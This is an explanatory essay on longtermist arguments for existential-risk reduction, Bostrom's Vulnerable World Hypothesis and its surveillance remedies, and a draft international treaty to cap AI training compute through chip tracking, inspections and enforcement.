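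Many longtermists expect later centuries to be much safer. They think we live in a "time of perils", in which we have dangerous technology but haven't yet learned to manage it. Thorstad shows that, if they are right and the dangerous period is short, much of the case for reducing this century's risk would hold. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity probably won't survive until the safe period.

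Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, for example, but not obviously from a hostile superintelligence. He does leave open the possibility that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

That possibility is awkward for anyone who wants a world authority for longtermist reasons. In Thorstad's simple model, an authority that removed all risk for three centuries and then collapsed would add only three centuries of value. The astronomical numbers require risk to stay very low for thousands of centuries. A world authority would have to be nearly permanent to achieve that, and permanence is what makes a bad authority so dangerous. An authority that states can easily dissolve has a lower q but does less to secure the distant future.

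Thorstad also objects that Bostrom assumes a steady population of a billion, while birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. He cites a projection in which births settle at 1.66 per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people ever live, over 300,000 times fewer than Bostrom's figure. He admits that a forecast that far ahead is shaky, and even a modest rise in birth rates would change the result.

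The best reply to Thorstad is probably that nobody knows which model is right. Someone might think there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk falls to 0.01% a century after two dangerous centuries. In that future, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries, or about 16 after allowing for the nine-in-ten chance that the model is wrong. The average across models therefore depends mostly on the optimistic ones. That seems reasonable at one in ten, but people can make the same argument from a one-in-a-billion possibility if the imagined future is large enough.

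### Tiny chances and unknown effects

If we always multiply probability by value, a tiny chance of a large enough benefit outweighs any certain benefit. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism". For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10^36 lives would be worth far more than saving a million people for certain, which most people find absurd.

One way out is to assume a limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion happy, free people and observes that few of us would swap it for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. But it seems suffering can always get worse. If badness has no limit while goodness does, the possibility of a hellish future could outweigh all the good ones, and survival might not be worth the risk.

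Longtermists can also reply that the risks they worry about aren't tiny. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If he is even roughly right, a treaty that lowered the risk by several percentage points would have more than a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. Fanaticism is therefore a serious objection to Bostrom's example of lowering the risk by one-millionth of a percentage point, and to a donor with very little influence, but a much weaker objection to a plan for governments. Still, such estimates are largely judgement. People at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and people who attend such conferences are probably more worried than most.

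Another objection is that we are clueless about the distant effects of our actions. A world authority might stop a pandemic, but it might also block research that would have stopped a worse one, or develop surveillance methods that a later tyrant uses. We can't list all such effects, let alone add them up, and we may not even know whether the total is positive.

The usual reply is that extinction is different because it is permanent. We may have no idea what people will be doing in a million years, but we know there will be none if we die out now. This is a good reason to prevent extinction by simple means, such as stockpiling vaccines, but a much worse reason to create a powerful institution, whose side effects could also last.

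*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the view that only extinction lasts, mainly because AI might be able to enforce a set of laws indefinitely. If that view were right, and even dictatorships faded over a long enough time, q would hardly matter and the argument for an authority would be much stronger.

The longtermists' models are sensitive to details too. One by the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on health. Preventing extinction is the better use of the money if the continuing risk is below about 1.3% a century. Tarsney assumes that people will eventually spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. When Thorstad assumed that they would spend a thousand years building up each planet before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15%. It would be odd to rely heavily on a conclusion that depends so much on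 how people will settle space.

### Large stakes and present harm

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary objects that if a tiny cut in extinction risk outweighs everything else, it could "justify almost any means, however seemingly callous or appalling", including the deaths of millions. Crary accepts that many longtermists oppose violence but thinks their theory gives them few safeguards against it. She also argues that the theory makes present suffering look minor. A climate disaster that killed huge numbers of people, mostly poor, would matter less to a longtermist than an event that killed everyone, even if the climate disaster was already happening.

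Longtermists can reply that they, too, can accept rights that no amount of future benefit overrides. That answers the charge in principle, but in an emergency, an official who believes that 10^16 lives are at stake will be under great pressure to make an exception. A world authority would put such officials in charge of inspections and punishments, so its limits would have to be set in law and not left to anyone's private ethics.

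Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue for prevention without relying on the enormous numbers. They agree that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because a government that took it seriously might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which governments already use for road safety.

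They consider a ten-year American programme of vaccines, protective equipment, disease monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

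The weak point is the 0.1 figure, which is a judgement. If the true figure is below about 0.06, the programme costs more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more realistic, but they rely heavily on Ord's estimates of the risks, and the benefit would be smaller if those estimates are too high.

Their approach gives a more modest argument for global coordination. A programme that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be a bad deal for the United States alone, but a good one for a group of countries that shared the cost. The approach also limits what governments should spend, which Bostrom's numbers don't. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to that limit in politics, because other people may reasonably fear what longtermists would do with "imperfectly accountable power". That commitment is hard to enforce, so Shulman and Thornley also suggest writing the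 test into law.

But counting only people now alive doesn't always favour caution. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and superintelligence might greatly extend and improve their lives, so in his models it is often best to accept even a high chance of catastrophe. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, notes that in some cases the best choice in these models is to launch at once with a 95% chance of doom, and finds this very unlike Bostrom's earlier work. In his post introducing the paper, Bostrom warns that he has left out the perspective that aims to minimise existential risk, along with other important factors.

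For many settings of the models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a blog post about the paper, quotes the paper's slogan for this plan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If several developers were close to AGI, even a brief pause would probably require an agreement between them. A ban lasting decades is much harder to justify to people who would die while waiting, unless they also care about future generations.

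## Does the risk of a civilisation-destroying invention justify worldwide policing and governance?

Even people who don't care about the distant future might want a stronger world authority if the alternative were an invention that killed a billion people next year. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers such inventions by comparing technological discovery to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that wrecks any civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation takes extraordinary precautions. Nobody has pulled one out yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people can't un-invent something once they know how to make it.

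Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's version, he also finds that a bomb can be made from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass, without plutonium or enriched uranium. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students wonder what the danger was, and some of them work it out. Banning the materials is hopeless because glass and metal are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, and the police raid their homes and execute anyone they find with banned materials.

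### What the hypothesis says

Bostrom claims that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features. States can't watch and intercept people well enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

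Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government, and he thought a disaster on this scale would be.

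An invention could do this much damage in four ways. In the first, which Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, as in the easy-nukes story. A technology that does more harm per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

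In a Type-2a vulnerability, governments have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War, each side had submarines that could hit back after a nuclear attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. If a new technology had made submarines easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each would have feared that the other was about to attack first.

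A Type-2b vulnerability arises when huge numbers of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive than ours, so that burning fuel warms it by 15 or 20 degrees. He guesses that half the world's people might do something ruinous if it saved each of them even 1% of their income.

Type-0 is an accident. Scientists correctly calculated before the first atomic test in 1945 that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. But in 1954, scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

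### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing, and effective global governance. He thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, but that slowing the most dangerous research makes sense. Changing motives could help if only a few governments had a destructive technology, but it can't solve the easy-nukes problem, because a few hundred people among billions whose motives didn't change would be enough to destroy civilisation.

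Policing deals with individuals, so it does little about a government tempted to strike first. It might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Dealing with governments is the job of global governance. Some dangers would need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that didn't monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk. Bostrom would call that country "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused to monitor them because its constitution protected privacy.

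To show what extreme policing could look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. He intentionally gives its parts Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. Software checks the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer or send the police or a drone. Wearers can take the tag off only in places that have sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and software watch the officers.

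Bostrom reckons the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. That is a hypothetical future price, and even then the total would be over $1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money overall by preventing a lot of ordinary crime.

Bostrom describes his reasons for surveillance and global governance as pro tanto, meaning that they count in favour but other reasons can outweigh them, and he does not say that states should build such a system. He says the strength of these reasons is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He leaves that question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He also acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might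 never allow anyone to try an alternative. Some readers, including the investor Peter Thiel, have nonetheless treated the paper as a plea for world government.

Bostrom's claim is conditional but still strong. He says that a *general* ability to survive inventions like easy nukes would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, and that in some cases the surveillance would have to be running before anyone made the discovery.

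### How good would the policing have to be?

Suppose a technology lets one person devastate civilisation, and 80 people are willing and able to use it. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any given year. These numbers are illustrative. The chance that all 80 fail in a year is 0.99^80, or about 45%, so the yearly risk of devastation is about 55%.

If the police stop 99% of the attempts that would have succeeded, each person's yearly chance falls to 0.01%, and the total risk falls to about 0.8% a year. But over a century, those 80 people or their replacements would have 8,000 yearly chances between them. The risk over the century is therefore 1 − 0.9999^8000, or about 55%, the same as the risk in a single year without the police. To get the risk over a century below 1%, the police could let through only about one in 8,000 of the attempts that would have succeeded.

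The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| People willing and able | Yearly chance of success for each | Attempts stopped | Risk in a year | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1% | None | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 80 | 1% | 99% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 80 | 1% | 99.99% | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 1% | 99% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 8,000 | 1% | 99% | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 80 | 0.01% | None | 0.8% | 55% |

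If each attacker is a hundred times less competent, the world without special policing is as safe as the heavily policed one in the main example. Policing that stops 99% of attempts barely helps if there are a hundred times more attackers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today.

But he gives that figure for people who could each destroy a city, and near-perfect policing works much better when devastation takes many successful attacks than when it takes only one. If 8,000 people each tried once to destroy a city of a million, police who stopped 99% of them would limit the losses to about 80 cities and 80 million people. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it is far below Bostrom's threshold.

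The calculation also assumes the danger lasts for a hundred years. If an effective defence were developed after ten years, the risk in the main example would be about 8%. Arrests would also lower the risk, unless new plotters kept replacing those arrested.

The police would also have to avoid targeting innocent people. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, a world of 8 billion people would have 8 million false alarms and at most 80 real plotters. Officers could clear most of those flagged by watching the recordings. Bostrom imagines that, after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even then, with 80 plotters, the authorities could wrongly jail no more than 8,000 people, or one in a million.

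### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a November 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, planes or computers allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, as people often claim. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do; the heaviest weapons still needed large support teams.

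This is decent evidence that no gradual trend had appeared by 2018, but much weaker evidence against the sudden jump Bostrom describes. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who said he spoke as an expert in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Data on bomb sizes up to 1944 would have supported his prediction.

Nielsen also argues that an easy way to wreck the planet could exist even though it has never happened by accident. Natural processes combine things at random, and there are far too many combinations for all of them to have occurred. A person who understands the chemistry, however, can look in the right place. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would have no reason to suspect that a little oxygen and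 a spark could set the whole surface burning.

Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it is about every technology people might ever invent. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that such inventions are extremely unlikely even without stronger policing, and complains that many technology enthusiasts simply assume this. He seems right that neither view deserves to be the default. But that is a problem for Bostrom, because his case for surveillance depends on how likely a black ball is.

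Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, tried to quantify the danger. His model has one parameter for biotechnology, based on data from the medical database PubMed, and another for psychology and society. Even with optimistic values for the second, it gives our civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries. Any steady risk builds up in such a model, as it does in the 80-person example, so after 80 times the median survival time only one civilisation in 10^24 would be left. But the result depends on how many of the people who could end civilisation would do it, which is what we know least about.

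Hanson's objection about the downsides of governance is harder to answer. Bostrom says almost nothing about them, on the grounds that people already know them. Hanson replies that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of governance should also look for unfamiliar harms. He warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around extreme, unlikely events tend to turn out badly. Governance could also lead to extreme outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship.

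### Finding the danger in advance

Bostrom mostly treats inventions as random draws from the urn. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would rather map them in advance. He thinks researchers could do this because technologies build on one another, as in the "tech tree" that shows players of strategy games what each discovery leads to. Researchers could then mark the dangerous branches, and governments could steer away from them. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who knows roughly what each group of parts does and which parts tend to fail.

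A mechanic has seen thousands of cars break down, though, while nobody has seen a civilisation do so. Ćirković admits that the mapping might be very hard, but says that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible and that sceptics bear the burden of proof. That seems too generous to the idea. Attackers could also use the map to work out where to look. Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told a journalist that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Another physicist read the interview and worked out the design. A rough map would still help in deciding which fields need watching, provided that its makers kept some details secret.

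Ćirković's other proposal is to study people who want destruction and try to reduce their number. He argues that totalitarian rule creates many of them. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance that led to tyranny could produce more people like her and make the world more vulnerable.

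The example comes from fiction, and Ćirković has no data on how large the effect would be. In the 80-person example, surveillance that stopped 99% of attempts would have to make the number of attackers a hundred times larger before it did more harm than good. If it stopped only half of them, doubling the number of attackers would cancel the benefit. So the vicious circle is a much stronger objection to unreliable surveillance than to the near-perfect kind, and governments are far more likely to end up with the unreliable kind.

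Bostrom also argues that shrinking the residual would help little. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk from inventions like easy nukes by only about 5–10%, because we have so little idea how destructive such an invention would be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker, or ten, or many thousands. If the number could lie anywhere across three to six factors of ten, with each factor equally likely, halving the residual would make a difference in only that small share of cases. But the same reasoning limits what policing can achieve. Stopping 99% of attempts is like making the residual a hundred times smaller, which would remove between a third and two-thirds of the risk. That is a large gain, but well short of the safety that would make universal surveillance easy to defend.

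### Collapse without an attacker

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes how civilisation could collapse without a black ball or anyone who wants destruction. Useful inventions make society more efficient and more tightly connected, until one failure can bring down everything else. In the basic model, a system needs all of its parts, and each part has a chance F of failing. The chance that the whole system fails is then one minus the product of all the (1 − F) terms. For a hundred parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, that is 63%.

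Farming, which once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, now depends on satellites, microchips and remote servers. Farmers may not be able to return to the old methods, because they have thrown out the equipment and the people who knew how to use it have gone. Such dependencies can also be hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Companies also spend too little on preventing such failures, because a company can lose no more than its own business, however much damage its collapse does to everyone else.

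Manheim admits that worldwide collapse would happen only if several uncertain conditions held at once, and that engineers can design robust systems, as they did with computer networks. But if he is right, surveillance would not reduce this danger, and a worldwide system might even add to it, since so much would depend on one complicated technology. Manheim wants investment in technology that makes society more resilient, though he still sees a role for global governance and for limits on some inventions.

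### Who would hold the powers?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about the consequences of describing distant risks as security threats. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by claiming that something precious is in mortal danger. A specific threat such as an approaching army eventually passes, but a risk may be so vague and far off that emergency measures against it can spread and never end. They also ask who would speak for "humanity", and fear that a "global security elite" would protect its own interests in everyone's name. They call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign of where this thinking can lead.

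Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry have misread Bostrom, whose measures grow harsher only as the danger grows. That is fair to the paper, but Hobson and Corry have a point about how governments might use it. Bostrom himself says that, for this one argument, a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would suffice. A government that wanted such power could quote the argument and leave out the caveats. Still, people can misuse any warning about a serious danger, including a true one, and Hobson and Corry don't show that the danger is small. They leave open whether treating these risks as security problems would bring needed cooperation or weaken normal politics.

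Timing makes the abuse problem worse. Bostrom points out that a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. So he considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, and concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". States would then risk tyranny from the day they finished the system, without knowing whether they would ever need it.

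He suggests dividing control, so that the system works only if several independent bodies agree and each official sees no more than they need to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, suggests protecting privacy by using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards. Nielsen asks whether designers could create "provably beneficial surveillance" that catches catastrophic plots and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged that Apple seems to do little harm with what it knows about him, even though it knows far more than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple can't arrest him, and he can stop buying its phones. He is also very uneasy about solutions that give more power to the people who build technology.

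Such safeguards could make abuse harder, but the people in charge might not keep them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that better surveillance could help to stop bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but also lists it among the technologies that could lock in one group's values. A surveillance system would help plotters who already run the government.

The argument for global governance is stronger than the argument for mass surveillance, at least where the danger comes from governments. Bostrom notes that the nuclear powers spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War and still failed to remove a threat that all of them recognised. States do sometimes succeed, as they did in protecting the ozone layer. An agreement against a dangerous weapon requires inspectors in laboratories and military bases, but it doesn't require everyone to wear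 a camera at home.

### Defences and targeted limits

Bostrom supports speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, such as systems that spot disease outbreaks early. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a similar idea called "d/acc". Nielsen likes the idea but points out that markets supply too little protection, since much of it is a public good. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

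Defence is at a disadvantage because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that deterrence doesn't work here as it does between nuclear powers, so each dangerous technology would need its own defence, and it leaves open whether defenders could find one. Some inventions may have no good defence. But Bostrom counts an invention as a black ball only if ordinary defences fail against it, so better defences could mean fewer black balls.

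Targeted limits are meant to keep the dangerous capability away from most people, as controls on uranium are. For biology, Bostrom suggested in 2019 that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that laboratories and hobbyists would not own DNA synthesis machines. The companies could check who their customers were and refuse suspicious orders. He also suggested licences for amateur biologists, background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of equipment, and protection for whistleblowers.

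These measures would work best in the first years after a discovery, when only specialists with the right equipment could use it. They would also need some international coordination. The United States tightened its checks on laboratory staff after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, but Bostrom noted that a determined attacker could look for a country with weaker rules. He thought the existing rules paid too much attention to samples of germs, when the greater danger increasingly came from information and equipment.

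Bostrom objects that targeted limits cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while. That is true, but several imperfect measures together can reduce the risk a lot. In the 80-person example, suppose that controls on DNA keep nine in ten attackers from getting what they need, that ordinary police work stops nine in ten of the remaining plots, and that vaccines and air filters contain nine in ten of the outbreaks that follow. One attempt in a thousand then gets through, and the risk over a century is about 8%, compared with 55% for surveillance that stops 99% of attempts on its own. The real risk would be higher if a clever attacker could find one route around all three measures. These measures would also do very little in a world of easy nukes, with no scarce ingredient to control and no defence to build. Universal surveillance makes most sense if we live in such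 a world, which nobody has shown so far.

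## How would a treaty limiting advanced AI work, and how close are states to one?

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, but people have begun to draft one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote fifteen articles, each with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. They admit that the political will doesn't exist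 yet and that many of their numbers are guesses.

### What the draft would forbid

Under the draft treaty, each member state would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to develop superintelligence.

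The draft's main limits apply to training, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Like MAGIC, it would ban training that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and the threshold is the same.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23, to modify an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10^22, up to those limits | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
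| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |

These limits would have stopped the leading developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

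A limit on computing would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 operations today with about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in four years (10^24 divided by 3^4), just above the monitoring threshold. A small group of chips that would now take two years to do the job would then take nine days.

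The draft therefore also bans research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered machines, and better AI chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing this work as well. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, which they call "normally a bad idea". The restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft for a democracy to accept, because they would make it illegal to share some ideas. The United States has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but its Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped the case.

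### Tracking the chips

Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, so the draft would control AI through chips, much as earlier planners sought to control nuclear technology through uranium. Anyone with a cluster that has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a site that the government had declared to the treaty's technical staff. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

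States would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips, and would have to request it 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own growing chip industry, so production may become less concentrated.

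At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. A training run in the monitored range could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in the building, approved it in writing.

### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would run the treaty as the first members of an Executive Council, which could add other members and would act only by consensus. The Council would appoint the head of the technical staff, and any Council member could veto the staff's decisions.

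Any state could request a surprise inspection of another, and if the Council agreed, inspectors would get access within 24 hours. But the Council needs consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. No single state can do that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations, giving them all the data the technical staff collect, and forbidding anyone to interfere with their satellites.

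Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of who has power over AI. That is realistic, and the two strongest members probably wouldn't sign anything else. But India or France would have to accept foreign inspectors and amendments they couldn't vote on, while the two strongest members could block enforcement against themselves. The nuclear treaty's unequal terms have caused lasting resentment, even though that treaty, unlike this one, has a board on which many countries sit.

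### Cheating, refusing and leaving

If the Council found that a state had broken the rules, it could impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. An attacking state would have to act in proportion to the threat, explain publicly what it was targeting, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not annex territory or overthrow the target's government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

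All this would apply to countries that never joined. They would also find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to sign.

The legal basis for force is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it ever allows a state to strike first. Members could agree not to complain about strikes on one another, but they couldn't give up the rights of a country that hadn't signed. The state that wanted to attack would also judge the evidence itself. The Council would review the decision afterwards, and the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

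Scher and colleagues point to the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Those cases show that governments will sometimes sabotage or bomb a weaker country's facilities. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, although either might risk it if the other seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. The threat of force is therefore least believable against the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

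A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Other states could still attack it later if it started dangerous work. Scher and colleagues made this right to withdraw much narrower than in most treaties because of North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also mention the option of both powers installing switches in each other's chip clusters that could shut the clusters off permanently.

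### What inspectors could find

Verification works best on very large data centres. These have their own substations, give off a lot of heat and can use as much power as a small city, so satellites can spot them. Smaller ones are much easier to miss. The times in this table come from Scher and colleagues, who assume efficient use of the chips.

| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Can outsiders find it? |
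|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

Inspectors could also compare the register with chip makers' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect states to find every cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, if they have prepared, and the smallest within two years. That seems optimistic, since the same researchers estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who hid 1,000 of those could break the main limit in less than two weeks.

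That would be a serious violation, but not necessarily a dangerous one, because the limit is deliberately low. If a dangerous model needed a hundred times as much training, the same 1,000 chips would take more than three years to produce it. Inspectors can safely miss small clusters as long as dangerous models need big ones. The treaty relies heavily on the research ban to keep that true, and the ban is also the hardest part to check.

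Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff between them in 2025, and perhaps only hundreds were critical to the work. Governments could interview these people and track where they worked. A secret project on that scale would probably leak, but a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers, or a team inside a military base, might go unnoticed.

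Inspectors would also find it hard to tell from a distance what a chip is doing. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so inspectors could require slow cables, which would prevent most training but still allow finished models to run. But current chips have no tamper-proof way of reporting their own use. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips able to resist a government's attempts to falsify their reports. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

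Running a model may be a bigger problem than training one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research much just by being run. Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering. A treaty signed now would have to require monitoring of how permitted models are used. Scher and colleagues say this would be more invasive and that nobody knows how well it would work.

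### How the limits would end

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse, but they leave the details open.

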